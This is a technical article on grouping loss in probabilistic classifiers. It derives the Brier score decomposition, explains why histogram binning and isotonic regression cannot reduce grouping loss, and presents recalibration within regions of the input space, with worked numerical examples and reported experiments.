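# Reducing grouping loss by recalibrating within regions: partition-based recalibration and multicalibration compared with histogram binning and isotonic regression

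## Calibration loss and grouping loss

A probabilistic classifier answers a yes-or-no question with a score between 0 and 1, which its users read as the probability of "yes". Hospitals, for example, use such classifiers to estimate the chance that a patient has a disease. The usual minimum requirement is that the scores be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 should have the disease. Many classifiers are not calibrated after training. Standard corrections such as histogram binning and isotonic regression replace each score with the frequency of positive cases at or near that score.

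Grouping loss is the error that arises when cases with different probabilities share a score. A calibrated classifier can still have grouping loss, because calibration only requires each score to match the average outcome among the cases that receive it. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a cancer-risk classifier that assigns 0.6 to a set of people, 60% of whom have cancer. Half of those people could belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer, and the other half to a subgroup in which only 20% do. The classifier would still be calibrated, although 0.6 is too low for the first subgroup and too high for the second.

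Recalibration that uses only the score cannot distinguish inputs that have the same score but different true probabilities. Recalibration within separate regions of the input space also uses the input, as does multicalibration, which requires calibration on many overlapping groups at once. Evaluating either method first requires separating grouping loss from the classifier's other errors.

### Scores, true probabilities and the calibration curve

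Let x be everything the classifier receives about a case, and let the label Y be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The score f(x) is the probability the classifier outputs. The true probability q(x) is the probability that Y = 1 given x. If x holds a patient's age and one blood test result, q(x) is the frequency of the disease in an unlimited population of people of that age with that result. In practice, q(x) is unknown.

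The calibration curve c(p) is the actual fraction of positives among cases with score p, and a classifier is calibrated when c(p) = p for every score it gives. Each case x is positive with probability q(x), so c(p) is also the average of q(x) over the cases with score p, and the derivation below uses this form.

Estimating the curve requires a calibration set, which is labelled data held out from training. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, warn that a correction fitted on the training data can make calibration look better than it is. The classifier was trained on those labels, so its scores match them more closely than they will match new ones.

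In a small made-up example, a classifier gives only two scores, 0.4 and 0.8, and its inputs fall into two regions, A and B, which might be two clinics. Each of the four combinations of score and region contains a quarter of the cases. At score 0.4, the true probability is 0.1 in region A and 0.5 in region B. At score 0.8, it is 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B. Averaging over the regions gives c(0.4) = 0.3 and c(0.8) = 0.7, so both scores are 0.1 too high.

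### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and label. It combines every kind of error, so a single value gives little information about the cause. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 could be nearly as good as the task permits, or far from it.

The split takes two steps. First, hold x fixed. With probability q the label is 1 and the squared error is (1 − f)²; with probability 1 − q the label is 0 and the squared error is f². The expected error for that input is therefore

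q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain f, so no choice of score can change it.

Second, insert the calibration curve between f and q by writing f − q as (f − c) + (c − q). Squaring gives

(f − q)² = (f − c)² + 2(f − c)(c − q) + (c − q)².

Now average over all the cases that share one score. Among them f − c is a single fixed number, while c − q averages to zero because c is the mean of q. The middle term drops out. With E for the average over all cases, what remains is

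Brier score = E[(f − c)²] + E[(c − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)].

The three terms are the calibration loss (CL), the grouping loss (GL) and the irreducible loss. The calibration loss is the average squared gap between the score and the calibration curve. The grouping loss is the average variance of the true probability among cases that share a score. The irreducible loss remains even when every score equals the true probability.

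Kull and Flach (2015) proved the split in this form in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*. An older decomposition had only two parts, calibration loss and "refinement loss", which combines grouping loss with irreducible loss. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) traces the term "grouping loss" to a 2014 paper by Kull and Flach, and the underlying observation to Murphy and Winkler, who noted in 1977 that a classifier can have no calibration loss and still miss the true probabilities. Tasche also considers "information gap loss" an acceptable name, since the term measures the information about the label that is in x but not in the score.

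The same split holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability. Each rule has its own divergence in place of the squared gap. For log-loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the grouping loss is the information x gives about the label beyond what the score gives.

In the running example the terms come out as follows.

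| Score and region | True probability q | Calibration curve c | (f − c)² | (c − q)² | q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.4, B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.8, A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.8, B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The calibration loss is 0.01, the grouping loss 0.04 and the irreducible loss 0.17, which add up to a Brier score of 0.22. Computed directly for each cell, the squared errors are 0.18, 0.26, 0.34 and 0.10, which also average 0.22. Replacing the score 0.4 with 0.3 and 0.8 with 0.7 would calibrate the classifier and lower the Brier score to 0.21, but the grouping loss would still be 0.04.

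Grouping loss depends on which cases share a score and is indifferent to what that score is. Kull and Flach's own worked example shows this with eight cases and two classifiers. Both classifiers give 0.9 to the first four cases. The other four, of which two are positive, get 0.3 from one classifier and 0.4 from the other. Moving from 0.3 to 0.4 halves the calibration loss, from about 0.031 to 0.016, and leaves the grouping loss at 0.031 and the irreducible loss at 0.188. (Kull and Flach sum the Brier score over both classes, as Brier originally did, so the figures they print are twice these.)

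The irreducible loss is irreducible only for a classifier that has no information beyond x. Suppose the clinics add a test, and it shows that the cases with score 0.4 in region B, which all had a probability of 0.5 given x, are an even mix of cases at 0.2 and cases at 0.8. A classifier using the new test could remove 0.09 of the cell's irreducible loss of 0.25, but not the remaining 0.16. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado write this as a fourth term in the decomposition. With x fixed, calibration loss and grouping loss together are usually called "epistemic" uncertainty, which a better model can reduce, and the rest is called "aleatoric". *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms this way.

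### Calibrated scores are not true probabilities

Calibration requires that, among cases with f(x) = p, a fraction p have label 1. A much stricter condition is f(x) = q(x) for every x. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) warns that the two are easy to confuse, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues collected examples of the confusion in an appendix to *Beyond Calibration*. In one example, a 2020 paper by Kartik Gupta and others defines a classifier as calibrated if its outputs "match the true probabilities of correct class assignments". In another, a 2016 encyclopedia article by Flach says that a calibrated classifier approximates the true class probabilities "in some sense". This is a milder slip because Flach gave the correct definition first, but it still assumes that the true probabilities behind each score vary little.

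The assumption can fail completely. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and the classifier gives every case a score of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated because half of all cases are positive, but grouping loss accounts for 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25.

The classifier above is no more accurate than a coin toss, but a calibrated classifier can have the best possible accuracy and still give every case the wrong probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022) built an example that gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.7. The true probabilities vary among the cases with each score, but they average to that score and never cross 0.5. For instance, suppose half the cases with score 0.2 have a true probability of 0.05 and half have 0.35, while half the cases with score 0.7 have a true probability of 0.55 and half have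 0.85. The classifier is calibrated because each pair averages to its score. Its accuracy is the best possible because every true probability is on the same side of 0.5 as its score, so predicting "no" at 0.2 and "yes" at 0.7 matches what a forecaster who knew q would predict. If the two scores are equally common, that accuracy is 75%, yet every score differs from the case's true probability by 0.15.

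Accuracy doesn't detect this error because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls. The true probabilities can vary freely as long as they don't cross 0.5 and the excesses and shortfalls cancel at each score. After recalibration to 0.3 and 0.7, every score in the running example is off by 0.2, but accuracy is 70%, the highest possible because half the cases are toss-ups.

Two-score classifiers are artificial, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues also constructed a version that resembles the last layer of a neural network. Such a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and maps it to a score between 0 and 1, so changing the input without changing the sum doesn't affect the score. They let the true probability rise in one such direction and fall by the same amount in the opposite one, with equally many cases on either side. The resulting classifier is calibrated, and if the variation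 is small enough it is also as accurate as possible, yet its scores differ from the true probabilities almost everywhere. This proves that the situation can occur with an ordinary model design, but how often it does occur has to be measured.

### What one label per case cannot reveal

A large enough calibration set is sufficient to estimate the calibration loss, which depends only on the scores and the fraction of positives at each score. Grouping loss is harder to estimate because it depends on q(x), and we observe only a single 0 or 1 for each case.

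In the cell with score 0.4 in region B, half the labels are positive, and every case is assumed to have a true probability of 0.5. But x might contain some detail that nobody has yet recognised and that settles the outcome, so that half the cases have a true probability of 1 and the other half 0. With only one label per case, the labels would have the same distribution in both situations. If the outcomes are settled, the cell's irreducible loss falls from 0.25 to 0 and its grouping loss rises from 0.04 to 0.29. Over all four cells, the grouping loss rises from 0.04 to 0.1025, while the sum of grouping and irreducible loss remains 0.21. That sum is the average of c(1 − c), which can be estimated from the data, but single labels are not enough to determine how much of it is grouping loss.

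*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) compares a population in which everyone has a 60% risk of violent reoffending with one in which 60% are certain to reoffend and 40% never will. If we draw two people at random from either population, the chances of seeing two, one or no reoffenders are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. The chances also match for samples of any size, so more data of the same kind does not help tell the populations apart. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) makes the general point that we cannot even tell from observed outcomes whether the individual probabilities are all 0 or 1 or lie somewhere in between.

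A second, independent label for each case helps distinguish ambiguous cases from a mix of clear ones. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) give the example of X-rays to which a model assigns a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. If every scan is truly ambiguous, two doctors judging independently will answer yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no equally often. If the scans are a mix of clear yes and clear no cases, the doctors will always agree.

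Two labels per example give the grouping loss directly. Both labels are positive with probability q², so subtracting c² from the fraction of double positives at a given score gives the variance of q. At score 0.4 in the running example, that is 0.13 − 0.09 = 0.04. The method suits tasks where several people can label the same image, but not outcomes that happen only once, such as a patient's survival or a loan's default.

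One could instead estimate q(x) by finding many cases with identical x and counting outcomes. This works with two or three coarse features, but no input ever recurs when x is a scan or a long medical record. For such data, *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves that any confidence interval for q(x) that is valid whatever the distribution of the data must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, at least as often as its stated confidence level. If the true probability is 0.5 for everyone, Barber's bound implies that a 90% interval must have an average length of at least 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, however large the sample is.

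Narrower intervals require an assumption, for example that q changes smoothly with x, and are only as trustworthy as that assumption. Averages of q need no such assumption, because the fraction of positives in any region with enough labelled cases estimates the average true probability there. With one label per case, the 0.1 and the 0.5 at score 0.4 are such averages. The spread between them contributes 0.04 to the grouping loss at that score however q varies within the cells, so the grouping loss there is at least 0.04.

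## What histogram binning and isotonic regression can and cannot fix

With enough labelled data, histogram binning and isotonic regression remove almost all calibration loss. Neither can lower grouping loss, and both raise it whenever they give the same output to scores with different values on the calibration curve.

### Histogram binning

Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan introduced histogram binning in 2001 to correct the scores of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that tends to be overconfident. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, describe the procedure:

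1. Sort the calibration set by score and cut it into B bins with equal numbers of cases, give or take one.
2. In each bin, compute the fraction of cases with label 1.
3. Give every new case the fraction for the bin that its score falls in.

With 1,000 calibration cases and five bins, each bin holds 200 cases. If the lowest bin covers scores up to 0.12 and 30 of its cases are positive, every new case in that range gets an output of 0.15.

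These are equal-mass bins. Equal-width bins split the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. They are common in calibration plots, but if a classifier rarely gives middling scores, the middle bins are nearly empty and their fractions of positives are mostly noise. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Distribution-free binary classification* that any fixed division of the cases into finitely many bins gives calibrated outputs as the calibration set grows. But for a finite sample, their guarantee depends on the number of cases in the emptiest bin, which is a reason to prefer equal-mass bins.

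For equal-mass bins, Gupta and Ramdas give a guarantee with usable numbers. Let n be the size of the calibration set. With probability at least 1 − α, the output of every bin is within ε of the true fraction of positives in that bin, where

ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

and ⌊n/B⌋ is the number of cases per bin, rounded down. The formula applies to a version that leaves the cases on the bin boundaries out of the averages. Zadrozny and Elkan's original includes them, which adds at most 1/⌊n/B⌋ to ε. With ten bins and 2,900 calibration cases, the original method is within 0.1 in every bin with 90% probability. Halving ε takes about four times as many cases.

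The guarantee is "distribution-free", meaning it requires no assumption about the classifier or the shape of the calibration curve. It does require that the calibration cases and future cases be drawn independently from the same population. Scores must also be continuous, or the method must break ties at random.

This was hard to prove because the same cases determine both the bin boundaries and the fractions. Earlier proofs avoided the problem by splitting the calibration set and using one part for each. Gupta and Ramdas showed that the split is unnecessary, because once the boundary scores are fixed, the cases between two boundaries behave like fresh independent draws from that range. Avoiding the split reduces the number of cases needed. For the output to be within 0.1 for 90% of new cases, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy in every bin at once, the older bound requires about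 17,500 calibration cases with ten bins, and the new one requires about 1,500. On a dataset of credit defaults, the method reached this accuracy with 1,000 cases when they split the data and 500 when they didn't.

Gupta and Ramdas suggest five bins for 1,000 calibration cases, ten for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, which keeps ε below about 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06 respectively. Fewer bins make the guarantee tighter. With a single bin, about 150 labels are enough to be within 0.1 with 90% probability, but everyone gets the same output.

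### Isotonic regression

Zadrozny and Elkan proposed isotonic regression for calibration in 2002. It finds the function of the score that has the smallest squared error on the calibration set among all functions that never decrease. The usual algorithm, called "pool adjacent violators", works as follows:

1. Sort the labels by score and treat each label as a block of its own.
2. Wherever a block has a higher average than the next block, merge the two and give the merged block their joint average.
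3. Repeat until the averages no longer fall anywhere.

Suppose the labels, sorted by score, are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second label is higher than the third, so the algorithm merges them into a block with average 0.5. The values are now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. They never decrease, so the algorithm stops. One merge can lead to others. In the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, the third and fourth labels merge to 0.5. That is lower than the second label, so all three merge to 2/3. The fifth label is lower still, so it joins the block and reduces the average to 0.5. The result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1. A new case gets the value of a nearby block.

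Isotonic regression is therefore a form of binning in which the labels determine the bins. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes a proof that the errors within each block sum to zero, so the outputs are exactly calibrated on the calibration set. This does not guarantee calibration on new cases. If every negative in a small calibration set has a lower score than every positive, the method outputs only 0 and 1, which are unlikely to be correct for all new cases.

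Lars van der Laan and others showed in 2023 that, on new cases, the average gap between the output and the actual fraction of positives shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), provided that the calibration curve does not fluctuate too much. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) gave the first guarantee that does not depend on the shape of the curve. The guarantee assumes only independent draws and labels of 0 or 1, and its bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/6), apart from a logarithmic factor. At that rate, halving the bound takes at least 64 times as many calibration cases, compared with eight times as many at the n^(−1/3) rate.

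Their proof bounds the number of different values isotonic regression can output. Each output is the fraction of positives in a block of cases, and no two blocks have the same fraction. Blocks of one case can only give 0 or 1, blocks of two add only 1/2, and blocks of three add 1/3 and 2/3, so many different outputs require large blocks. Eighteen cases can give at most seven values, which are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1. The maximum for n cases is about 0.88 × n^(2/3), or roughly 90 values for 1,000 cases. Because there are few blocks, most cases are in blocks large enough for the fraction of positives to be a reasonable estimate.

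The bound is too loose to use on real calibration sets. With the constants in the proof and the largest possible number of blocks, it is above 1 even for a million cases, though the gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Rossellini and colleagues think the true rate is closer to n^(−1/3) when the probability of a positive label rises with the score. For now, someone who needs a provable error margin from a few thousand labels has to use histogram binning.

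Isotonic regression assumes that the calibration curve never falls, as Perez-Lebel et al. (2025) note. If that assumption is false, the calibration guarantee still holds, but the method loses information. Suppose 70% of cases with score 0.4 and 30% of cases with score 0.8 were positive. If the two scores were equally common, isotonic regression would merge them and output 0.5 for both. That output is calibrated, but it no longer distinguishes two groups that the original scores separated.

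### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Some methods fit a smooth curve with one or two parameters. Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, replaces the classifier's raw output s with 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))), choosing a and b to make the calibration labels as likely as possible. Temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and others proposed for neural networks in 2017, divides the network's raw output by a single number T before converting it to a probability. In a yes-or-no task, a T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. With so few parameters to estimate, these methods need few labels, and they work well when the true calibration curve has roughly the shape they fit.

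Scaling methods such as Platt scaling have no distribution-free calibration guarantee. A 2020 theorem by Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas shows that a method can have a useful guarantee of this kind only if its outputs come from a countable set of values. Platt scaling gives different scores different outputs, so when scores are continuous, each output occurs only once in the calibration set, and one label is not enough to estimate the fraction of positives at that output. Barber's result for individual inputs holds for the same reason.

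### Why no function of the score lowers grouping loss

Every method described so far applies a function g to the score, so its output for input x is g(f(x)). The effect on grouping loss follows from the law of total variance. If we divide a set of cases into subsets, the variance over the whole set equals the average variance within the subsets plus the variance of the subset averages.

Take all the cases that share one output, and divide them according to their original score. The quantity of interest is the true probability q. Among cases with the same original score its average is c(f), the value of the original calibration curve. Hence

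Var(q | g(f)) = E[Var(q | f) | g(f)] + Var(c(f) | g(f)).

The left side, averaged over all outputs, is the grouping loss after recalibration. The average of E[Var(q | f) | g(f)] is the original grouping loss, because cases with the same original score always get the same output. This gives

GL(g(f)) = GL(f) + E[Var(c(f) | g(f))].

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove the identity for every proper scoring rule in an appendix to *Beyond Calibration*. The added term is an average of variances, so it cannot be negative. Replacing the score with a function of itself therefore cannot lower grouping loss.

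The added term is zero if g maps different scores to different outputs, as Platt scaling does when a is not 0. It is also zero under perfect recalibration, when g(f) = c(f), because only scores with the same value on the calibration curve merge. If g merges scores with different values of c, grouping loss rises.

In the running example, the scores 0.4 and 0.8 have calibration-curve values of 0.3 and 0.7. A method that puts both scores in one bin outputs the average of these values, 0.5, for everyone. Each value is 0.2 away from that average, which adds a variance of 0.04 and doubles the grouping loss to 0.08.

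| Output | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Recalibrated, 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| One bin, 0.5 for everyone | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The single bin is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is worse than that of the miscalibrated original.

A Brier score of 0.21 is the best that any function of the score can achieve here. *V-ECE* (2026) shows that, for any strictly proper loss, the calibration curve is the best predictor of the label from the score alone, and the calibration loss is how much worse the original score does. Once that loss is zero, no function of the score can do better than the score itself. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado likewise write that recalibration cannot directly reduce the grouping term unless it changes how well the score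 separates cases.

Score-only calibration would be enough if the score ranked all cases in the order of their true probabilities, with ties only where the true probabilities are equal. Tasche calls such a score "strongly comonotonic" with the true probability, and warns that calibrating any other score risks a loss of accuracy. The score in the running example doesn't meet this condition, because regions A and B share both scores.

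### The cost of merging scores

Histogram binning always merges scores because it gives every score in a bin the same output. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that, for an already calibrated classifier, N equal-width bins add at most 1/(4N²) to the grouping loss, and exactly 1/(12N²) if the scores are spread evenly within each bin. With ten bins, the increase is at most 0.0025, and about 0.0008 for evenly spread scores. It can be much larger for a miscalibrated classifier whose calibration curve is steep inside a bin.

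Using more bins reduces the error from merging scores but leaves fewer labels for estimating each bin's fraction of positives. Suppose the scores are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. With n labels and B bins, each fraction comes from n/B labels, and the average of p(1 − p) over all scores is 1/6, so sampling noise adds about B/(6n) to the Brier score. Merging adds 1/(12B²). The sum is smallest when B is the cube root of n, which for 1,000 cases means ten bins and a total increase of about 0.0025. The five bins Gupta and Ramdas suggest give a tighter guarantee in every bin, but the same calculation puts their total increase at about 0.0042.

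Binning also distorts measurements. If some scores in a bin are too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel, so the measured calibration loss is too small. The measured grouping loss is too large because it includes variation created by binning. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate this excess and subtract it.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it often merges them into one block with the same output, which creates a tie in the ranking. ROC-AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. The five-label example has six pairs of a positive and a negative case, and the original order is right for five of them, an AUC of 0.83. Isotonic regression turns the wrongly ordered pair into a tie, which raises the AUC to 0.92.

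These mergers can never lower the AUC on the calibration set, but they can on new cases. If the true probability of a positive label rises with the score inside a block, merging the block discards a correct ordering and raises grouping loss. A hospital that uses scores to decide which patients to see first can keep that ordering by breaking ties with the original score. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive a do not change the order of the cases.

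### Measurements before and after isotonic regression

In 2022, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated how much grouping loss remains in neural networks after recalibration. They tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 of those classes. There were too few images to study each class separately, so the label recorded whether the model's top answer was correct, and the score was its confidence in that answer. They fitted isotonic regression on half of the images and measured the losses on the other half. The grouping loss figures are lower bounds, estimated by comparing regions of the input space at the same score.

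| Model | Accuracy | Calibration loss before | Calibration loss after | Grouping loss before | Grouping loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-16 | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Inception | 27.3% | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| DenseNet-121 | 23.9% | 0.059 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
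| AlexNet | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The 15 models had calibration losses between 0.009 and 0.200, and isotonic regression reduced all of them to at most 0.001. The estimated grouping loss rose in six models, fell in five and stayed the same in four, never changing by more than 0.003. By the identity above, true grouping loss cannot fall, so the five decreases must come from error in the estimates.

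ConvNeXt Tiny had the largest grouping loss of the 15 models, 0.039 after recalibration. Its calibrated score therefore typically differs from the true probability by at least about 0.2 (the square root of 0.039). The model was strongly overconfident in one part of the input space and underconfident in another, and the two errors cancelled in the calibration curve. At the same confidence, models were right more often than average on sketches and less often on embroidery and tattoos.

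Grouping loss was much smaller on images like those the models had been trained on. On the ordinary ImageNet validation photographs, the estimate was at most 0.003 for all 27 networks, including larger versions of the original 15. It reached 0.030 on photographs with heavy artificial snow, but only 0.016 on photographs with a random mix of 19 kinds of corruption, possibly because different corruptions shift the errors in different directions and the shifts partly cancel.

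The same pattern appeared in text. BART, a language model from 2019, was tested after further training to recognise five of the ten topics in a collection of questions from Yahoo Answers. On new questions about those five topics, its accuracy was 88.2% and its estimated grouping loss was 0.000. On the other five topics, accuracy fell to 71.1% and estimated grouping loss was 0.015, both before and after isotonic regression. The estimate is a lower bound that misses variation inside the regions, so an estimate of zero does not prove that there is no grouping loss. Still, the contrast between seen and unseen topics suggests that distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use, makes grouping loss worse.

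In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked the language models LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B about people's birth years, business founders and song composers, with about 10,000 questions on each topic. They obtained confidence scores both by asking the model to state a probability and by using SelfCheckGPT, which asks the same question several times and measures how far the answers contradict each other.

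In all 12 combinations of model, method and topic, the calibration loss was larger than the estimated grouping loss, usually many times larger. Most of the measured error was therefore the kind that score-only recalibration can remove. The largest grouping loss was 0.096, for Mistral-7B's stated confidence about composers, where the calibration loss was 0.95. (These figures are on a scale where the Brier score can exceed 1, so they are not directly comparable with those for images.)

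The average loss can be small even when errors are large for particular groups. For Mistral-7B's answers about birth years, SelfCheckGPT had a calibration loss of 0.013 and an estimated grouping loss of 0.002. When Chen and colleagues grouped the people in the questions by nationality, the scores were well calibrated for Americans and French people but badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

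These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and current models could have more or less grouping loss. The identity holds for current models too, so any grouping loss they have will remain after histogram binning or isotonic regression.

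## Recalibrating separately within regions of the input space

A correction that uses the input as well as the score can give different outputs to cases with the same score. The simplest version divides the input space into regions and corrects the scores in each region separately.

### The corrected score

A partition divides the input space into regions that do not overlap, such as clinics or age bands. Let P(x) be the region that contains x. It must be possible to work out the region from the input alone, because a new case has no label yet. In 2025, Perez-Lebel and colleagues proposed replacing the score with

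f_P(x) = E[Y | f(x), P(x)],

which is the average outcome among cases with the same score in the same region. They named the method Grouping Loss Adaptative Recalibration (GLAR). Cases that share a score (in practice, a score bin) and a region form a cell, so the output for x is the fraction of positives in its cell.

With a single region, GLAR is the same as histogram binning. If every input were a region of its own, f_P(x) would equal the true probability q(x), but one label per input is not enough to estimate it. Useful partitions lie between these extremes.

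In the running example, the fractions of positives in the four cells are 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. A patient with score 0.4 now gets 0.1 at clinic A and 0.5 at clinic B. Every output equals the true probability, so the calibration loss and the grouping loss are both 0. The Brier score is 0.17, all of it irreducible, whereas no function of the model's score alone can get below 0.21.

Correcting each cell also improves the ranking of the cases. The original classifier ranks every case with score 0.8 above every case with score 0.4, although the 0.8 cases in region A and the 0.4 cases in region B are equally likely to be positive. The correction gives these two groups the same score and separates the remaining cells, which raises the AUC from 0.70 to 0.80. Accuracy stays at 70%, which was already the highest possible.

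### Why grouping loss falls

f_P is calibrated. Every case in a cell has the same output, so the cases with a given output v make up one or more whole cells. In each of those cells a fraction v of the cases is positive, so the same fraction is positive when we pool them.

The effect on grouping loss follows from the law of total variance, as it did for functions of the score. Take the cases that share a score and divide them by region. The average of q in each cell is f_P, so

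Var(q | f) = E[Var(q | f, P) | f] + Var(f_P | f).

Averaging over all scores gives the original grouping loss as a sum of two parts:

GL(f) = E[Var(q | f, P)] + E[Var(f_P | f)].

The grouping loss splits into the variance inside the cells, which is the residual grouping loss, and the variance between cells with the same score, which is the explained grouping loss. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel et al.) proves this split for every proper scoring rule.

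Now take the cases that share an output after the correction, and divide them by cell. The variance of q is again the average variance inside the cells plus the variance of the cell averages. But every one of these cells has the same average, namely the output itself, so the variance of the averages is zero. The grouping loss after the correction is therefore

GL(f_P) = E[Var(q | f, P)],

and subtracting it from the original gives

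GL(f) − GL(f_P) = E[Var(f_P | f)].

The reduction equals the explained grouping loss. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the average outcome at each score is the same in every region. In that case f_P is the calibration curve, and the method is equivalent to ordinary recalibration.

In the running example, the outputs at score 0.4 are 0.1 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.04. The outputs at score 0.8 are 0.5 and 0.9, with the same variance. The grouping loss therefore falls by 0.04, to zero. The correction also removes 0.01 of calibration loss, so the Brier score falls by 0.05, from 0.22 to 0.17.

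The result extends beyond the Brier score. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove a chain rule for any proper loss and any sequence of increasingly detailed information. When the sequence starts with the score, adds the region, and ends with the whole input, the expected loss splits into calibration loss, explained grouping loss, residual grouping loss and irreducible loss. For log-loss, the explained grouping loss is the information that the region gives about the label once the score is known, which is about 0.15 bits per case in the running example.

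### Merging cells and variation inside them

The corrected output is 0.5 both for score 0.4 in region B and for score 0.8 in region A, so it no longer distinguishes these cells. This does no harm, because the two cells have the same average and merging them adds no variance. It is still useful to store the original score and the region in case the correction is refined later, since the output alone does not identify the cell.

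Recalibrating within regions does not remove variation inside a cell. Suppose that at score 0.4 in region B, half the patients are younger, with a true probability of 0.3, and half are older, with a true probability of 0.7. Age is part of x, but the partition uses only the clinic. The cell's average is still 0.5, so GLAR gives the same output as before. The variance inside the cell is 0.04 and the cell holds a quarter of the cases, so a grouping loss of 0.01 remains.

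| Output | Calibration loss | Grouping loss, uniform cells | Grouping loss, one mixed cell | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Recalibrated by score, 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Recalibrated by cell, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The Brier score is the same in both situations, even though the irreducible loss is 0.16 if the cell is mixed and 0.17 if it is not. Dividing region B by age would show whether the cell is mixed and, if it is, lower the Brier score to 0.16.

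A finer partition never raises grouping loss if the average label in each cell is known exactly. In practice, these averages are estimated from a limited number of labels, and each additional cell makes the estimates noisier, which limits how fine the partition can be.

### Calibration in every region implies calibration overall

GLAR corrects all cells at once. An alternative is to apply a standard method, such as isotonic regression, separately to each region. If the outputs are calibrated in every region, they are also calibrated overall.

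Suppose a model outputs 0.3 for 200 cases in region A and 100 cases in region B. If it is calibrated in both regions, 60 of the cases in A and 30 of those in B are positive. Together, 90 of the 300 cases are positive, or 30%. Calibration in every region implies overall calibration for any output and any number of regions, because the overall fraction of positives is a weighted average of the regional fractions.

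If the fraction in every region is within 0.05 of the output, the overall fraction is too. The overall error is usually smaller than the regional errors, because regions where the output is too high offset regions where it is too low.

The converse does not hold, because the same cancellation can hide errors in individual regions.

### GLAR in practice

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested GLAR on six pretrained classifiers that detect hate speech. They divided the texts by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that the classifier's second-to-last layer produces. This partition can recover some of the information that the last layer loses when it computes the score, but not distinctions that earlier layers had already discarded.

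The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the labelled data into two parts.
2. Cut the scores into 15 bins with equal numbers of cases.
3. In each bin, use the first part to fit a decision tree with at most five leaves. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, and each leaf, or end point, is a region.
4. Use the second part to calculate the fraction of positives in each cell.
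5. Replace the scores with these fractions in bins where the estimated benefit is large enough, and use isotonic regression elsewhere.

There are at most 75 cells. The regions can differ from one bin to the next without affecting the proof, which requires only that the cells do not overlap. It matters that the tree and the fractions use separate data, because a tree selects splits that look informative partly by chance in the data used to build it.

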